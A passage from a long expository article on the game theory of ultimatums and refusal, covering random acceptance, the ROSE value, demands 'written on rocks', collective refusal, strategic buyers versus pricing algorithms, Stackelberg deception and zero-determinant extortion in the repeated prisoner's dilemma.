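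Random refusal also wastes value whenever the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If the proposer sincerely believes he deserves 6 of the 10 dollars and the responder believes an even split is fair, they lose the whole 10 dollars about one time in six. Some loss may be unavoidable. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining method can always capture all the available gains while giving nobody a reason to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky intended random acceptance to lose as little as possible without giving anyone a reason to lie.

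The losses continue for as long as the standards differ. One reader of Samin's post worried that in real disputes, where people disagree about far more than one sum of money, the rule could waste almost as much as never giving in. Agents could revise their standards after repeated refusals, but others could exploit an agent known to do that. Samin thinks children learning from one another should revise their ideas of fairness, but an adult dealing with complete strangers probably shouldn't.

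### The ROSE value as a standard of fairness

The ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), from 2022, is an attempt to supply the missing standard. For two players who can pay each other, the method works out the outcome when each player commits first, then averages each player's payoff over the two orders.

For example, in the two-by-two game where the committer plays Up or Down, the players can get at most 4 between them. If the committer goes first, it can play Up half the time, so that the responder gets 0.5 from either reply. A tiny payment then persuades the responder to play Right, and the committer gets almost 3.5. If the responder goes first, it can secure 1 by committing to Left, because the committer's best reply is Up, which gives the committer 2 and the responder 1. The committer does better to agree to a combination worth 4, giving the responder 1 and keeping 3. The average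 over the two orders is 3.25 for the committer and 0.75 for the responder.

Starting from Armstrong's variant gives the same figures. If each player regards the result of going first as fair, and each gets only what the other would allow it, the committer gets 3 and the responder 0.5. They then divide the unclaimed 0.5 equally.

When the committer plays the mixture with Up 49 percent of the time, it gets 3.49 if the responder accepts and 1.49 if the responder refuses. The committer's fair payoff is 3.25, so the responder should accept less than 88 percent of the time to keep the committer's average payoff below that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the ROSE value is 3 each because the game is symmetric.

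The method's main attraction is that it doesn't reward players for having certain weapons. Suppose one player gets a button that destroys some of the other player's payoff, no matter what that player does. Pressing it reduces the total and the victim's best available payoff by the same amount, so the button's owner can claim no more than before. Under an older method called the CoCo value, a player with a more destructive button gets a larger share.

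A threat to destroy something only if the victim disobeys can still be profitable, but the profit depends on what the threatener gains, not on how much harm it could do. If a new threat would gain its owner 10 dollars and cost the victim 100, the victim loses about 10. The inventor of the ROSE value doesn't consider it fully resistant to threats.

Some of its results are also hard to accept as fair. In the two-by-two game, the responder gets 0.75, less than the 1 it would have had if nobody had committed to anything. Suppose a baker has already made some bread and can only give it to a customer or throw it away, while the customer can only pay. The ROSE value then sets the price at about one cent. If instead a sale needs both parties' agreement, and the seller values an item at 5 dollars and the buyer at 13, the price is 9. The standard therefore depends heavily on which actions each party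 is assumed to have, and the parties often disagree about that.

When the players can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE solutions. In a bargaining game, each is at least as good for both sides as tossing a coin to decide which side gets its favourite outcome, which rules out the most lopsided bargains. But the players may still disagree about which solution to choose, or prefer a different standard. They would then again need a way to accept some offers they consider unfair.

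## Whether a refusal can change what is offered

A refusal is useful only if whoever chooses the policy reacts to it, or to the prospect of it. Committers range from objects that cannot react at all to learning algorithms that adjust their offer after every reply. A responder can sometimes change such an algorithm's later offers substantially.

### Demands written on rocks

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, an online essay, describes a symmetrical version of the ultimatum game. Two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise both get nothing. Suppose one player is a rock with "$9" painted on it. The other player gets $1 by naming $1 and nothing by naming more. A rock can't notice or foresee a refusal, so refusing gains nothing. The essay opens with a line from Arbital that makes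 the same point, that nobody should turn down a field because it "offers" an unfair amount of grain.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of decision theories that includes updateless decision theory. The essay uses the rock to argue that no agent, LDT or otherwise, does best in every problem.

1. Suppose X always names 1 against the rock. The rock then gets 9 in a game against X. A copy of X in the rock's place would average at most 5, because the copies are identical and have at most 10 to share. So the rock does better than X at the game of playing against X.
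2. Suppose X sometimes names more than 1 against the rock. X then averages less than 1 dollar, and a rock with "$1" painted on it would have done better.

Several readers disputed what this proves. One said that doing better in a single case is no more a sign of rationality than holding the winning lottery ticket. Another objected that X gives in to a rock but not to an agent that names 9, so the payoffs depend on what the player is as well as what it does. Arbital's notion of a fair problem excludes such cases. The essay's author replied that anyone who recommends a theory of choice should expect its followers to meet each other, so a game against X is a reasonable test of X.

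If a responder gives in to every rock, anyone who wants 9 dollars can paint one and leave it in front of her. The agent in the essay therefore gives in only to a natural rock. It refuses a robot built to demand 9 dollars and an agent that has rewritten itself to do so. A reader who defended this behaviour pointed out that building a rock to use against such an agent would earn the builder slightly less than 5 dollars on average, a figure that random acceptance would produce.

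These replies suggest that the responder should ask whether somebody chose the policy because of how she would react to it. If so, she is playing against the sender and should treat the demand as the sender's. If not, the demand is a fixed part of her circumstances, and she should take the dollar.

The test is hard to apply because a natural rock and a sent one look the same. Suppose a share s of the rocks she finds come from senders who would have offered 5 dollars if they had expected her to refuse. Giving in to every rock earns her 1 dollar each time, while refusing every rock earns her 5s dollars on average, which is more if s is above 20 percent. The share also depends on her rule, since senders will soon send more rocks to a responder who is known to give in to them.

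Motive is also too narrow a criterion. What matters to a responder is whether the policy would have been different if responders had refused it, whatever anyone intended. A shop may keep a high price because it has always charged that price and customers have kept paying. Nobody chose the price with any particular customer in mind, but it would not have lasted if enough customers had walked out.

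### Threatening a rock

*Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, a question posted online in 2025, reverses the roles by giving the responder the fixed policy. The game is again the prisoner's dilemma with a destructive third move, which here leaves both players with −100. A committer intends to defect if the responder cooperates, and threatens to use the destructive move if it doesn't.

The question quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock in its place, except against someone who will accept a loss to punish a particular way of making decisions. Nobody has a reason to use the destructive move against a rock that always defects. A player has a reason to set up the threat only if it predicts that the other player will give in. So an agent is better off being unable to give in, although it should still be able to move from mutual defection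 to mutual cooperation.

The questioner replies by describing a committer that also destroys rocks. It wants its other victims to see that turning into a rock won't protect them, and it accepts an occasional loss of 100 to keep them obedient. This committer has also become a rock. Should the responder still refuse and get −100?

The policy still fails Yudkowsky's test, because the committer destroys rocks only to influence everyone else. But the test is about which rule to adopt beforehand, so it doesn't reduce what a responder loses by refusing when it already faces a committer that will not change.

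Even so, a small minority of refusers would make the threat a losing policy, though a single refusal would not sway the committer. With the ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, the committer gets 5 from each responder that gives in. Compared with mutual cooperation, that is a gain of 2, while each refusal is a loss of 103. The policy therefore does better than mutual cooperation only if more than 98 percent of responders give in.

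### How many responders have to refuse

Suppose a committer meets many responders, sees only what share of them refuse, and must offer everyone the same policy. The skewed policy in the prisoner's dilemma earns it 3.5 per round from a responder that accepts and 2 from one that refuses, whereas full cooperation would earn it 3 from everyone. If a share r of responders refuse the skewed policy, the committer averages

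3.5(1 − r) + 2r = 3.5 − 1.5r,

which is less than 3 when r is above one third. More generally, with X, F and B as in the formula for partial refusal, the policy stops paying when

r > (X − F)/(X − B).

The table applies this to a population of 100 responders.

| Committer's policy | Refusers needed | Loss to each refuser, per round | Loss to all refusers, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects one round in eight | 21 | 0.625 | 13.1 |
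| Defects one round in four | 34 | 0.25 | 8.5 |
| Always defects, and threatens −100 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

Responders as a group have good reason to refuse the skewed policy. The 34 refusers together lose 8.5 per round until the committer switches, and the whole population then gains 75 per round.

Each refuser gives up its own 0.25, however, while all hundred responders share the gain, including the 66 that never refused. Economists call this free-riding. Suppose each responder fixes its rule before the committer chooses a policy. A responder's refusal then changes the policy only if exactly 33 others also refuse, in which case the responder gains 0.75 per round. If fewer others refuse, it loses 0.25, and if more do, its decision makes no difference. If it thinks every number of other refusers from 0 to 99 is equally likely, its expected gain from refusing is 0.0075 and its expected loss is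 0.0825, eleven times as much.

This game has more than one equilibrium. If nobody expects anyone else to refuse, nobody refuses. If exactly 34 are ready to refuse, each of them is decisive and none gains by dropping out. If 60 are ready to refuse, the committer offers full cooperation, so they lose nothing by being ready. But if a few committers keep offering the skewed policy regardless, each of the 60 loses a little by refusing them and has an incentive to leave the refusing to others. The number of refusers can then dwindle to 34, and if one more drops out, the skewed policy returns.

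A responder that deals with the committer only once, like the passing traveller, gets none of the later gain. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, note that earlier research on learning prices ruled out strategic refusal by assuming a new buyer in every round.

### Competition among responders

The one-in-three figure assumes that a committer must stay with a responder that refuses. Suppose instead that it can leave after one round and look for another. Over 100 rounds, full cooperation earns it 300, while the skewed policy earns it 350 minus 1.5 for each round with a refuser. It should therefore keep the skewed policy unless it expects more than 33 such rounds. If a share r of responders refuse, it will meet r/(1 − r) refusers on average before it finds one that accepts. This is more than 33 only if r is above 97 percent, compared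 with the threshold of a third when the committer can't leave. The committer's freedom to leave also makes refusing worse for the refuser, who may now have no partner at all.

Competition can push responders to do more than accept. Collina, Gupta and Roth (2024), in *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents*, give the example of a college endowment that hires one of several fund managers each period and pays perhaps 10 percent of what the manager earns above an index fund. The endowment chooses managers with a learning algorithm under which better results never reduce a manager's chance of being rehired. In the equilibria they study, each manager works at least as hard as it would with a guaranteed contract for the whole period. Good work earns a fee now and improves the chance of further fees, so a manager that held back effort to get a higher percentage would mainly help its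 rivals.

The result covers only equilibria in which managers do not react to what other managers have done. Collina and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists, but the restriction rules out collusion and threats by assumption. The result therefore does not cover managers who agree to refuse together and punish anyone who accepts. A union provides such an agreement when it calls a strike, and this is the usual remedy for free-riding among refusers.

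### Offers the responder cannot see clearly

A responder may also be unsure what it is refusing. In Wolitzky's model of unobserved offers, a committer claims some share of a pie worth 1, and the responder sees only a noisy signal of the claim. If the responder contests the claim, both get nothing. For example, a regulator sees one month's emissions from a new factory and decides whether to shut it down. The responder would do better to contest if the committer has claimed more than the whole pie, which the model allows.

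Every equilibrium of this game includes some refusals. If the committer always claimed less than the whole pie, the responder would know this, attribute any alarming signal to noise, and accept. The committer could then claim more without risk. If it always claimed more than the whole pie, the responder would always refuse. So in equilibrium he accepts only a claim of exactly the whole pie, which leaves him indifferent between accepting and refusing. He must still refuse when the signal is alarming, because otherwise the committer would claim even more.

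In the equilibrium with the fewest refusals, the responder accepts if the signal is below a cutoff. At this cutoff, the committer's gain from claiming slightly more equals its loss from the extra refusals. If the noise follows a bell curve, the two sides agree only 38 percent of the time when its standard deviation is as large as the pie, and about 95 percent of the time when it is a tenth of the pie.

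The refusals stop the committer from claiming more than the whole amount available, but the responder gains nothing from them, because his expected payoff is zero however clear the signal is. The committer bears the whole loss from the noise. It can't reduce this loss by announcing that its claim is modest, because a committer with a large claim would announce the same thing. A visible payment solves the problem only if it can be big enough to compensate the responder for the largest claim the committer could hide.

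Deterrence in repeated play works through a signal that both sides see, because they can treat some level of it as a limit. When the signal exceeds that limit, the responder has to contest the claim, even though accepting would be better for him at that moment. He has a reason to refuse because, if he accepted, both sides would take this as proof that deterrence had failed and move to permanent conflict.

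If only the responder sees the signal, nobody else can tell whether he has ignored it. For a wide range of strategies, he would then accept any claim he expected to be below 1, so the committer raises its claim to 1. Patient players can make refusals rare. But if a single refusal starts a permanent conflict, Wolitzky finds that even with rare refusals, the chance of being in conflict approaches certainty as time passes.

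### Buyers who refuse in order to lower the price

Refusal has the most effect on a committer that adjusts its policy to the replies it gets. Amin and colleagues studied automated exchanges that sell advertising space on web pages, where an auction often attracts only one bidder. The seller must then rely on its minimum price, which the same advertiser may face thousands of times a day.

A no-regret algorithm is a learning method that eventually does about as well as the best single price would have done against the same replies. If the buyer is honest and accepts any price below what the good is worth to her, the algorithm learns to charge almost that amount. But if she accepts only very low prices, the algorithm learns that higher ones earn nothing and lowers its price, and an algorithm with lower regret does so sooner. The no-regret guarantee still holds, because a very low price is the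 best one against a buyer who behaves this way.

Amin and colleagues propose a simple alternative. The seller starts at the highest possible price, 1, and reduces it by a fixed percentage after each refusal, never raising it again. Let v be the value of the good to the buyer, D her discount factor and β the fraction of the price that remains after a cut. With no fixed last round, refusing a price p once more is worthwhile if

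p > v(1 − D)/(1 − Dβ).

The table shows the result for a buyer who values the good at 0.8.

| D | Cut per refusal | Refusals by an honest buyer | Refusals by a strategic buyer | Price the strategic buyer ends up paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 3 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 1% | 23 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 3 | 25 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 23 | 91 | 0.40 |

Smaller cuts protect the seller because each refusal achieves less, though the seller also waits longer for its first sale. The right size of cut depends on the number of rounds, T. With cuts of about 1/√T, the seller's total loss, compared with charging an honest buyer her full value every time, is at most

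√T(4vH + 2v ln(1/v)) + v,

where H is the buyer's horizon, the sum of the weights she puts on all rounds. This is about 1/(1 − D), or 20 when D is 0.95. Over a million rounds, the bound for this buyer comes to about 64,000 out of a possible 800,000, or 8 percent. Over 10,000 rounds it is 80 percent, so the guarantee is worth little to a seller without a very long future.

Amin and colleagues also prove that every pricing algorithm loses at least H/12 against some buyer. With a horizon of 20 rounds, this is less than twice the maximum price in total, which hardly matters over a million rounds. But a buyer who doesn't discount has a horizon as long as the game, and the seller can then lose a twelfth of the maximum price per round, however long it has had to learn.

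This is because a seller can't both learn from such a buyer and use what it learns. If the seller sets prices at random, she has no reason to refuse a price below what the item is worth to her, so her replies soon reveal that value. Once the seller bases its prices on her replies, she changes how she replies. Against a buyer with unlimited patience, the seller does no better than if it ignored her past behaviour.

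These results favour sellers in markets where buyers are in a hurry. An advertiser promoting a film gets almost nothing from ad space that becomes available long after the release, while the seller can wait for its money. Amin and colleagues cite Edelman and Ostrovsky, who found evidence that bidders in search-advertising auctions behaved strategically, at the expense of the seller's revenue.

### Followers who imitate someone else

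A buyer who refuses good prices is in effect pretending to be a poorer buyer. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies this kind of pretence in general. In its main example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher chooses one to attack. The poacher loses 1 if caught. A type A poacher gets 3 from a successful attack on area 1 and one third from area 2, whereas type B gets 1 from either. The ranger doesn't know the poacher's type and tries to learn it from his choices. She gets 1 for catching him in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and loses 1 if she misses him.

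Against type A, the ranger's best policy is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives her 0.5 and the poacher 0. Against type B, she should split her time equally, which gives her 0. But if a type A poacher behaves like type B while she is learning, she settles on the equal split. He goes on attacking area 1, as type B would, and averages 1.

The ranger can defend against this deception with a small change to her patrols. When she believes she faces type B, she can patrol area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that a real type B poacher attacks area 2. A type A poacher who wants to pass for type B must then attack area 2 as well, where he loses on average. The change lowers her payoff by only 0.005 when the poacher really is type B. If both types are equally likely, she averages 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if poachers never lied and 0 if she ignored the possibility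 that they might. In other games a good defence may be much harder to find. Gan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can reliably find a defence that comes anywhere near the best one.

Pretence can also benefit both sides. Suppose the committer in a prisoner's dilemma moves first and the responder sees its move. The responder would defect either way, so the committer defects too. If the responder acts as though it preferred mutual cooperation, the committer learns that cooperating is worthwhile. The responder must then cooperate to keep up the pretence, and both do better than under mutual defection.

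*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) considers a committer that knows its own payoffs and learns the responder's best responses by trying out different policies. The responder picks a target policy and answers it with the reply it wants the committer to expect. It answers every other policy with whichever reply is worst for the committer. The target then looks like the committer's best option, provided that it gives the committer at least its maximin payoff, the most the committer can guarantee itself whatever the responder does.

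In the two-by-two game where the committer plays Up or Down, the committer's maximin payoff is 2. A responder that plays Right against Down and Left against any mixture that includes Up can therefore steer the committer to Down, where the committer gets 3 and the responder gets 1. This threat failed earlier, when the committer had no reason to believe it, but it can work on a learning committer, which sees the responder carry it out.

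A suspicious committer might check whether the replies could come from any real set of payoffs. Birmpas and colleagues show that this check hardly restricts the responder. The responder can always find false payoffs that justify its replies and lead the committer to a single best policy, with an arbitrarily small loss to itself.

A responder can gain a lot by acting as though his payoffs were different. In one of their games, the committer gets 1 if both players choose their first action, and 0 otherwise. The responder's first action gives him 1 if the committer plays its second action, and 0 otherwise. His second action is safe and always gives him, say, 0.1. If he responds honestly, the committer plays its first action 90 percent of the time, so it averages 0.9 and he averages 0.1. If he acts as though the safe action were worth 0.99, the committer has to play its second action 99 percent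 of the time to keep him from choosing the safe one. He then averages 0.99 and the committer 0.01.

The responder needs to know the committer's payoffs and must keep up the pretence, because an honest reply could reveal it. The calculation also compares only the policies that the committer settles on. If learning takes a long time, the responder may lose more from the bad replies he gives along the way than he gains from the final policy.

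A committer can instead exploit a responder that learns. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies responders that estimate each action's value from experience and are optimistic about actions they have tried less. The committer first gives one action high rewards, which raises its average, and then switches to a policy under which that action benefits the committer but no longer suits the responder. In a certain class of games, though not necessarily in all games, this earns the committer more than the Stackelberg payoff.

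### Slow learning as a defence

A committer can protect itself by reacting late. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider a committer that waits L rounds before it uses any reply. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Even if a refusal raised the responder's payoff from 0 to 1 in every round after the delay, this would be worth only

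D^L/(1 − D)

to the responder now. So it will never give up more than this amount in the present round. To keep the sacrifice below a small amount ε, the committer needs a delay of about H ln(H/ε) rounds, where H is again 1/(1 − D). With D at 0.95 and ε at 0.01, this is 152 rounds.

The same reasoning shows how long a committer must wait to make refusing a particular policy unprofitable. If the responder loses c by refusing once and gains g in every round after the policy changes, refusing doesn't pay when

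gD^L/(1 − D) < c.

The table gives the shortest such delay if a single refusal changes the policy permanently, which is the assumption most favourable to refusing. The last row is the mixture from the two-by-two game that leaves the responder almost indifferent.

| Committer's policy | c | g | Delay, D = 0.95 | Delay, D = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects one round in eight | 0.625 | 0.375 | 49 | 408 |
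| Defects one round in four | 0.25 | 0.75 | 80 | 568 |
| Plays Up 49 percent of the time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 121 | 777 |

A greedier committer has to wait longer, because its responders lose less by refusing and have more to gain.

Delay slows down honest learning too, so Haghtalab and colleagues look for ways to limit the slowdown. When a buyer's value for a good never changes, the seller can track the range that must contain it. The seller tries a price in the middle of the range for one round, then charges a safe price just below the range for many rounds before acting on the buyer's answer. By then the buyer has little to gain from lying, unless the price she turned down was very close to her value. The seller allows for this by leaving a margin of error when it narrows the range. Short waits are enough early on, when the range is wide and a small lie does little damage, but the waits get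 longer as the range narrows.

Ignoring constant factors, the seller's total loss over T rounds with a horizon of H grows as ln T + H ln H under this method, whereas the bound for steadily falling prices grows as H√T. For a million rounds and a horizon of 20, these expressions come to about 74 and 20,000. The improvement depends on the buyer's value staying fixed, since a seller that waits hundreds of rounds before using an answer would be slow to notice a real change in that value.

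The delay needed also depends on the responder's patience, which the committer may not know. Haghtalab and colleagues show that in some games, including the pricing problem, the committer can run several copies of its learning method with different delays and combine the results, with a moderate extra loss. No delay is long enough if the responder doesn't discount the future at all.

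## Who gives way first: extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A patient responder poses no threat to a committer that never reacts to refusals, provided that the responder gives way first. Researchers have studied this contest most thoroughly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a committer can hold its gains at a fixed multiple of the responder's by following a rule that depends only on the previous round.

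### A rule that fixes the ratio

With the payoffs used so far (5, 3, 2 and 0), a player that cooperates loses 2 and gives the other player 3, whatever the other does. Suppose the committer cooperates three times in four after a round in which the responder cooperated, and never after a round in which it defected. If the responder cooperates in a share y of all rounds, the committer cooperates in 0.75y of them. Their long-run averages are then

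- responder: 2 − 2y + 3(0.75y) = 2 + 0.25y;
- committer: 2 + 3y − 2(0.75y) = 2 + 1.5y.

The committer's gain over mutual defection is always six times the responder's. If the responder cooperates in every round, the responder gets 2.25 and the committer gets 3.5, the same payoffs as in the skewed bargain. But this committer doesn't need to read the responder's code or foresee anything.

An extortionate strategy holds the committer's surplus at a fixed multiple of the responder's, and this multiple is the extortion factor, χ. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist for every prisoner's dilemma and every factor above 1. Researchers had studied the game for decades without noticing them.

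### The general derivation

Most of this research uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so mutual defection now gives each player 1 instead of 2. A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round: p₁ after both players cooperated, p₂ after only the committer did, p₃ after only the responder did, and p₄ after both defected.

Press and Dyson call their strategies "zero-determinant" because the committer chooses its probabilities to make a certain determinant equal zero. A shorter argument than theirs leads to the same equation.

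1. Let v₁ to v₄ be the long-run shares of rounds that end in the four outcomes. The committer's overall rate of cooperation is v₁ + v₂.
2. The same rate is also p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄, because each move depends on the outcome of the round before. Subtracting one from the other gives (p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.
3. Let P be the payoff from mutual defection. For each outcome, the committer works out its own payoff minus P, less χ times the responder's payoff minus P. It then sets its probabilities so that the four coefficients in step 2 equal these amounts multiplied by a small positive number φ.
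4. The sum in step 2 is now φ times the same expression for the average payoffs, and it must be zero. Therefore

committer's payoff − P = χ(responder's payoff − P).

The table shows this calculation for χ = 3. Any φ up to 1/13 keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1, and Press and Dyson's example uses the midpoint, 1/26.

| Previous round | Amount from step 3 | Probability of cooperating | With φ = 1/26 |
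|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | 1 − 4φ | 11/13 |
| Only the committer cooperated | −13 | 1 − 13φ | 1/2 |
| Only the responder cooperated | 7 | 7φ | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing in the argument depends on how the responder plays. Press and Dyson prove separately that a responder can't escape the relation by remembering more rounds or by changing its strategy quickly. It can only choose a point on the line:

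| Responder's play | Committer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperates half the time at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, does as badly against the committer as constant defection does. It keeps the two players' long-run payoffs equal, while the committer's strategy keeps the committer's surplus (its payoff minus 1) at three times the other player's. Both conditions hold only when each player gets 1.

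Discounting changes the derivation in one respect. The first move doesn't follow from an earlier round, and it now has some weight in the total. For the relation to hold exactly, the committer must open by defecting and divide each of the four probabilities by the discount factor D. None of the results may exceed 1, so D must be at least

(2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1).

The minimum D is 0.69 for an extortion factor of 3, 0.86 for a factor of 1.5 and 0.96 for a factor of 1.1. Mild extortion takes more patience than severe extortion because the opening defection already puts the committer well ahead of a cooperative responder, and the committer cannot bring the ratio back down if later rounds count for little. With a factor of 3 and a high enough D, a responder that always cooperates still gets 1.91 and the committer gets 3.73.

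### Why this is an ultimatum

The responder does best by cooperating in every round, which also gives the committer its highest payoff on the line. If the responder always defects instead, it loses 0.91 per round and the committer loses 2.73. In general, a refusal lowers the committer's payoff by χ times as much as it lowers the responder's.

A committer that demands a larger extortion factor gets more if the responder accepts. As the factor grows, the committer's payoff approaches a limit of 13/3, or about 4.33, while the responder's falls toward 1, which it could get by defecting. At a factor of 10 the responder gets 1.31, so it gives up only 0.31 by refusing. By the break-even condition, a responder that hopes for 3 per round needs at least a 45 percent chance of success to refuse a factor of 3 permanently, but only 16 percent to refuse a factor of 10. These percentages don't allow for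 any delay.

According to Press and Dyson, whether the responder should consider refusing depends on whether it has a "theory of mind" about the committer, meaning that it thinks the committer can change its strategy in response. An "evolutionary" player, by contrast, only adjusts its own play to raise its own score. In their simulations with an extortion factor of 5, the responder improved its strategy in small steps and reached full cooperation in every run, scoring 1.59 while the committer scored 3.94. They haven't proved that this always happens.

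A responder with a theory of mind can refuse in the hope that the committer will lower its extortion factor. Press and Dyson say that if the committer sees signs of this, it has the same choices as a proposer in the ultimatum game and may lower the factor, perhaps to 1. But if the committer has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", refusing achieves nothing.

The two pieces of advice are hard to combine. A reader called Kindly, commenting on teageegeepea's forum post *extortionate strategy beats tit for tat in iterated prisoner*, pointed out that a committer which reviews its strategy after 100 moves is playing a strategy with a memory of 100 moves, not a zero-determinant one, so the extortion result doesn't apply. A committer that leaves itself room to bargain therefore loses the guarantee.

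The same mathematics lets a committer fix the responder's average payoff anywhere from 1 to 3 per round, whatever the responder does, but the committer cannot fix its own. For example, if the committer cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.2 after mutual defection and 0.4 after either of the other outcomes, the responder averages exactly 2. Two players who both know this could agree to set each other's payoff at 3. Neither could then gain by defecting, because neither could affect its own payoff.

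### Press against Akin

*At Lunch with Freeman Dyson*, a 2021 essay by Press, describes the extorted player's reasoning. The player notices that his opponent's gains are always five times his own, so he makes sure they both gain nothing, expecting her to notice and make a deal. But if she has set her strategy running and left, his best option is to give in. Dyson used to joke that he and Press had solved the prisoner's dilemma and that the winning strategy was to go to lunch.

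Akin's letter to Inference replied to this essay. He thinks of the players as still free to revise their strategies. Each watches the other long enough to estimate its strategy, responds, and watches again, which amounts to negotiating without words. They commit only at the end. During the negotiation, the extortioner threatens to hold out until the other player gives in.

Akin describes another threat that a player can use against extortion. He calls a strategy agreeable if it always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and generous if it sometimes cooperates after the other player has defected. An agreeable strategy is good if the other player can average 3 or more against it only when both average exactly 3. Tit for tat is good but not generous. A version that forgives a defection with a small probability g is both. With these payoffs, g must be below one third, because an opponent that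 alternated between cooperating and defecting would average (5 + 3g)/2, which reaches 3 when g is one third.

Suppose the responder plays this forgiving tit for tat with g = 0.2 against the extortioner with a factor of 3. Both then get less than 3, and either could end the standoff:

| | Committer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gives way | 2.13 | 1.38 |
| Responder gives way and always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
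| Committer switches to a good and generous strategy | 3 | 3 |

Akin finds the responder's threat more credible than the committer's. She would never get a payoff of 3 by giving in, and by holding out she can keep both players below 3, whereas both would get 3 if the committer changed strategy. Akin adds that this is a matter of opinion, and that Press favours the committer's threat.

The figures support Akin on his own assumptions. If neither player gives way, the committer loses 0.87 per round compared with giving way, and the responder loses only 0.53. Winning would earn the responder 1.09 more per round than giving way, and the committer 0.73 more. This assumes, however, that the committer can still change its strategy. If it can't, the bottom row of the table isn't available, and the responder must choose between 1.38 for holding out and 1.91 for giving way. Press and Akin therefore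 disagree more about which player is already committed when the other begins to think than about the value of each threat.

If both players extort, each holds the other to the payoff from mutual defection. This limits extortion in a population whose members copy successful strategies, because as extortion spreads, extortioners increasingly meet each other and gain nothing. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) makes this point and reports that extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes that live inside it.

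*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) also finds that these strategies evolve into less coercive ones, unless their users can recognize one another and avoid extorting each other. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), the winners are generous zero-determinant strategies, which forgive defections and take the larger share of any loss. They can replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy in all but the smallest populations. Press accepts such results but still recommends extortion to anyone fighting for survival in a mixed population, as long as not too many others do the same.

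### Strategies that make greed unprofitable

A responder can also commit to what Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, call an unbending strategy. They define a strategy as unbending if, against it, the extortioner's payoff falls steadily as the extortion factor χ rises and the extortioner's choice of φ affects neither player's payoff. An extortioner that wants to maximize its payoff will then lower χ towards 1, where the split is even.

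Generous zero-determinant strategies have this property. Suppose the responder cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 2/11 after only it cooperated, 1 after only the committer cooperated, and 4/11 after mutual defection. By the same derivation as before, this forces

3 − responder's payoff = 3(3 − committer's payoff).

The extortioner and the responder each hold the payoffs to a different straight line, so the payoffs must lie where the two lines cross. A higher χ tilts the extortioner's line and moves the crossing point down.

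| Extortion factor | Committer, if the responder always cooperates | Responder, if it always cooperates | Committer, against the unbending strategy | Responder, with the unbending strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 2.71 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 2.38 | 1.14 |

This is a form of partial refusal. At a factor of 3, the responder gives up 0.41 per round compared with full cooperation, less than half of what it would lose by always defecting. Every reduction in its factor raises the committer's payoff, so even small steps bring it towards a fair split. The responder doesn't have to judge offers or announce a threshold.

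Win-stay, lose-shift is a firm responder, but it is not unbending under the usual payoffs. It repeats a move that scored 3 or more and changes one that scored less. A committer playing against it gets 2.36 at an extortion factor of 3 and 2.47 at a factor of 5, so the committer gains by becoming greedier. The rule is unbending in harsher games, where a defector and a cooperator together get less than two defectors. Chen and Fu note that it can even score more than the extortioner in those games.

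Chen and Fu also consider a committer that can choose any rule based on the responder's last move, not just an extortionate one. In their games, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. If b is at least 1.62 times c, the committer does best by answering cooperation with cooperation against every strategy in one class of unbending strategies. In the four-round example, b is 3 and c is 2, which is slightly below that threshold, so against a few strategies in the class the committer would do best by always defecting.

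Even when full cooperation is best, a committer that learns in small steps may not find it. In one of their examples, with b at 3 and c at 1, the committer's payoff falls as it begins to answer cooperation with cooperation, and rises only once it does so more than one time in five. A committer that starts below that level would drift towards constant defection, which earns it about 1.29 instead of the 2 it could have had.

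Optimization can also produce unbending strategies that nobody designed to resist extortion. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) uses one called PSO Gambler, produced by a machine-learning algorithm. In its simulations of structured populations, the long-run share of PSO Gamblers stays almost constant as the extortion factor rises, and the presence of PSO Gamblers makes cooperation much more resilient.

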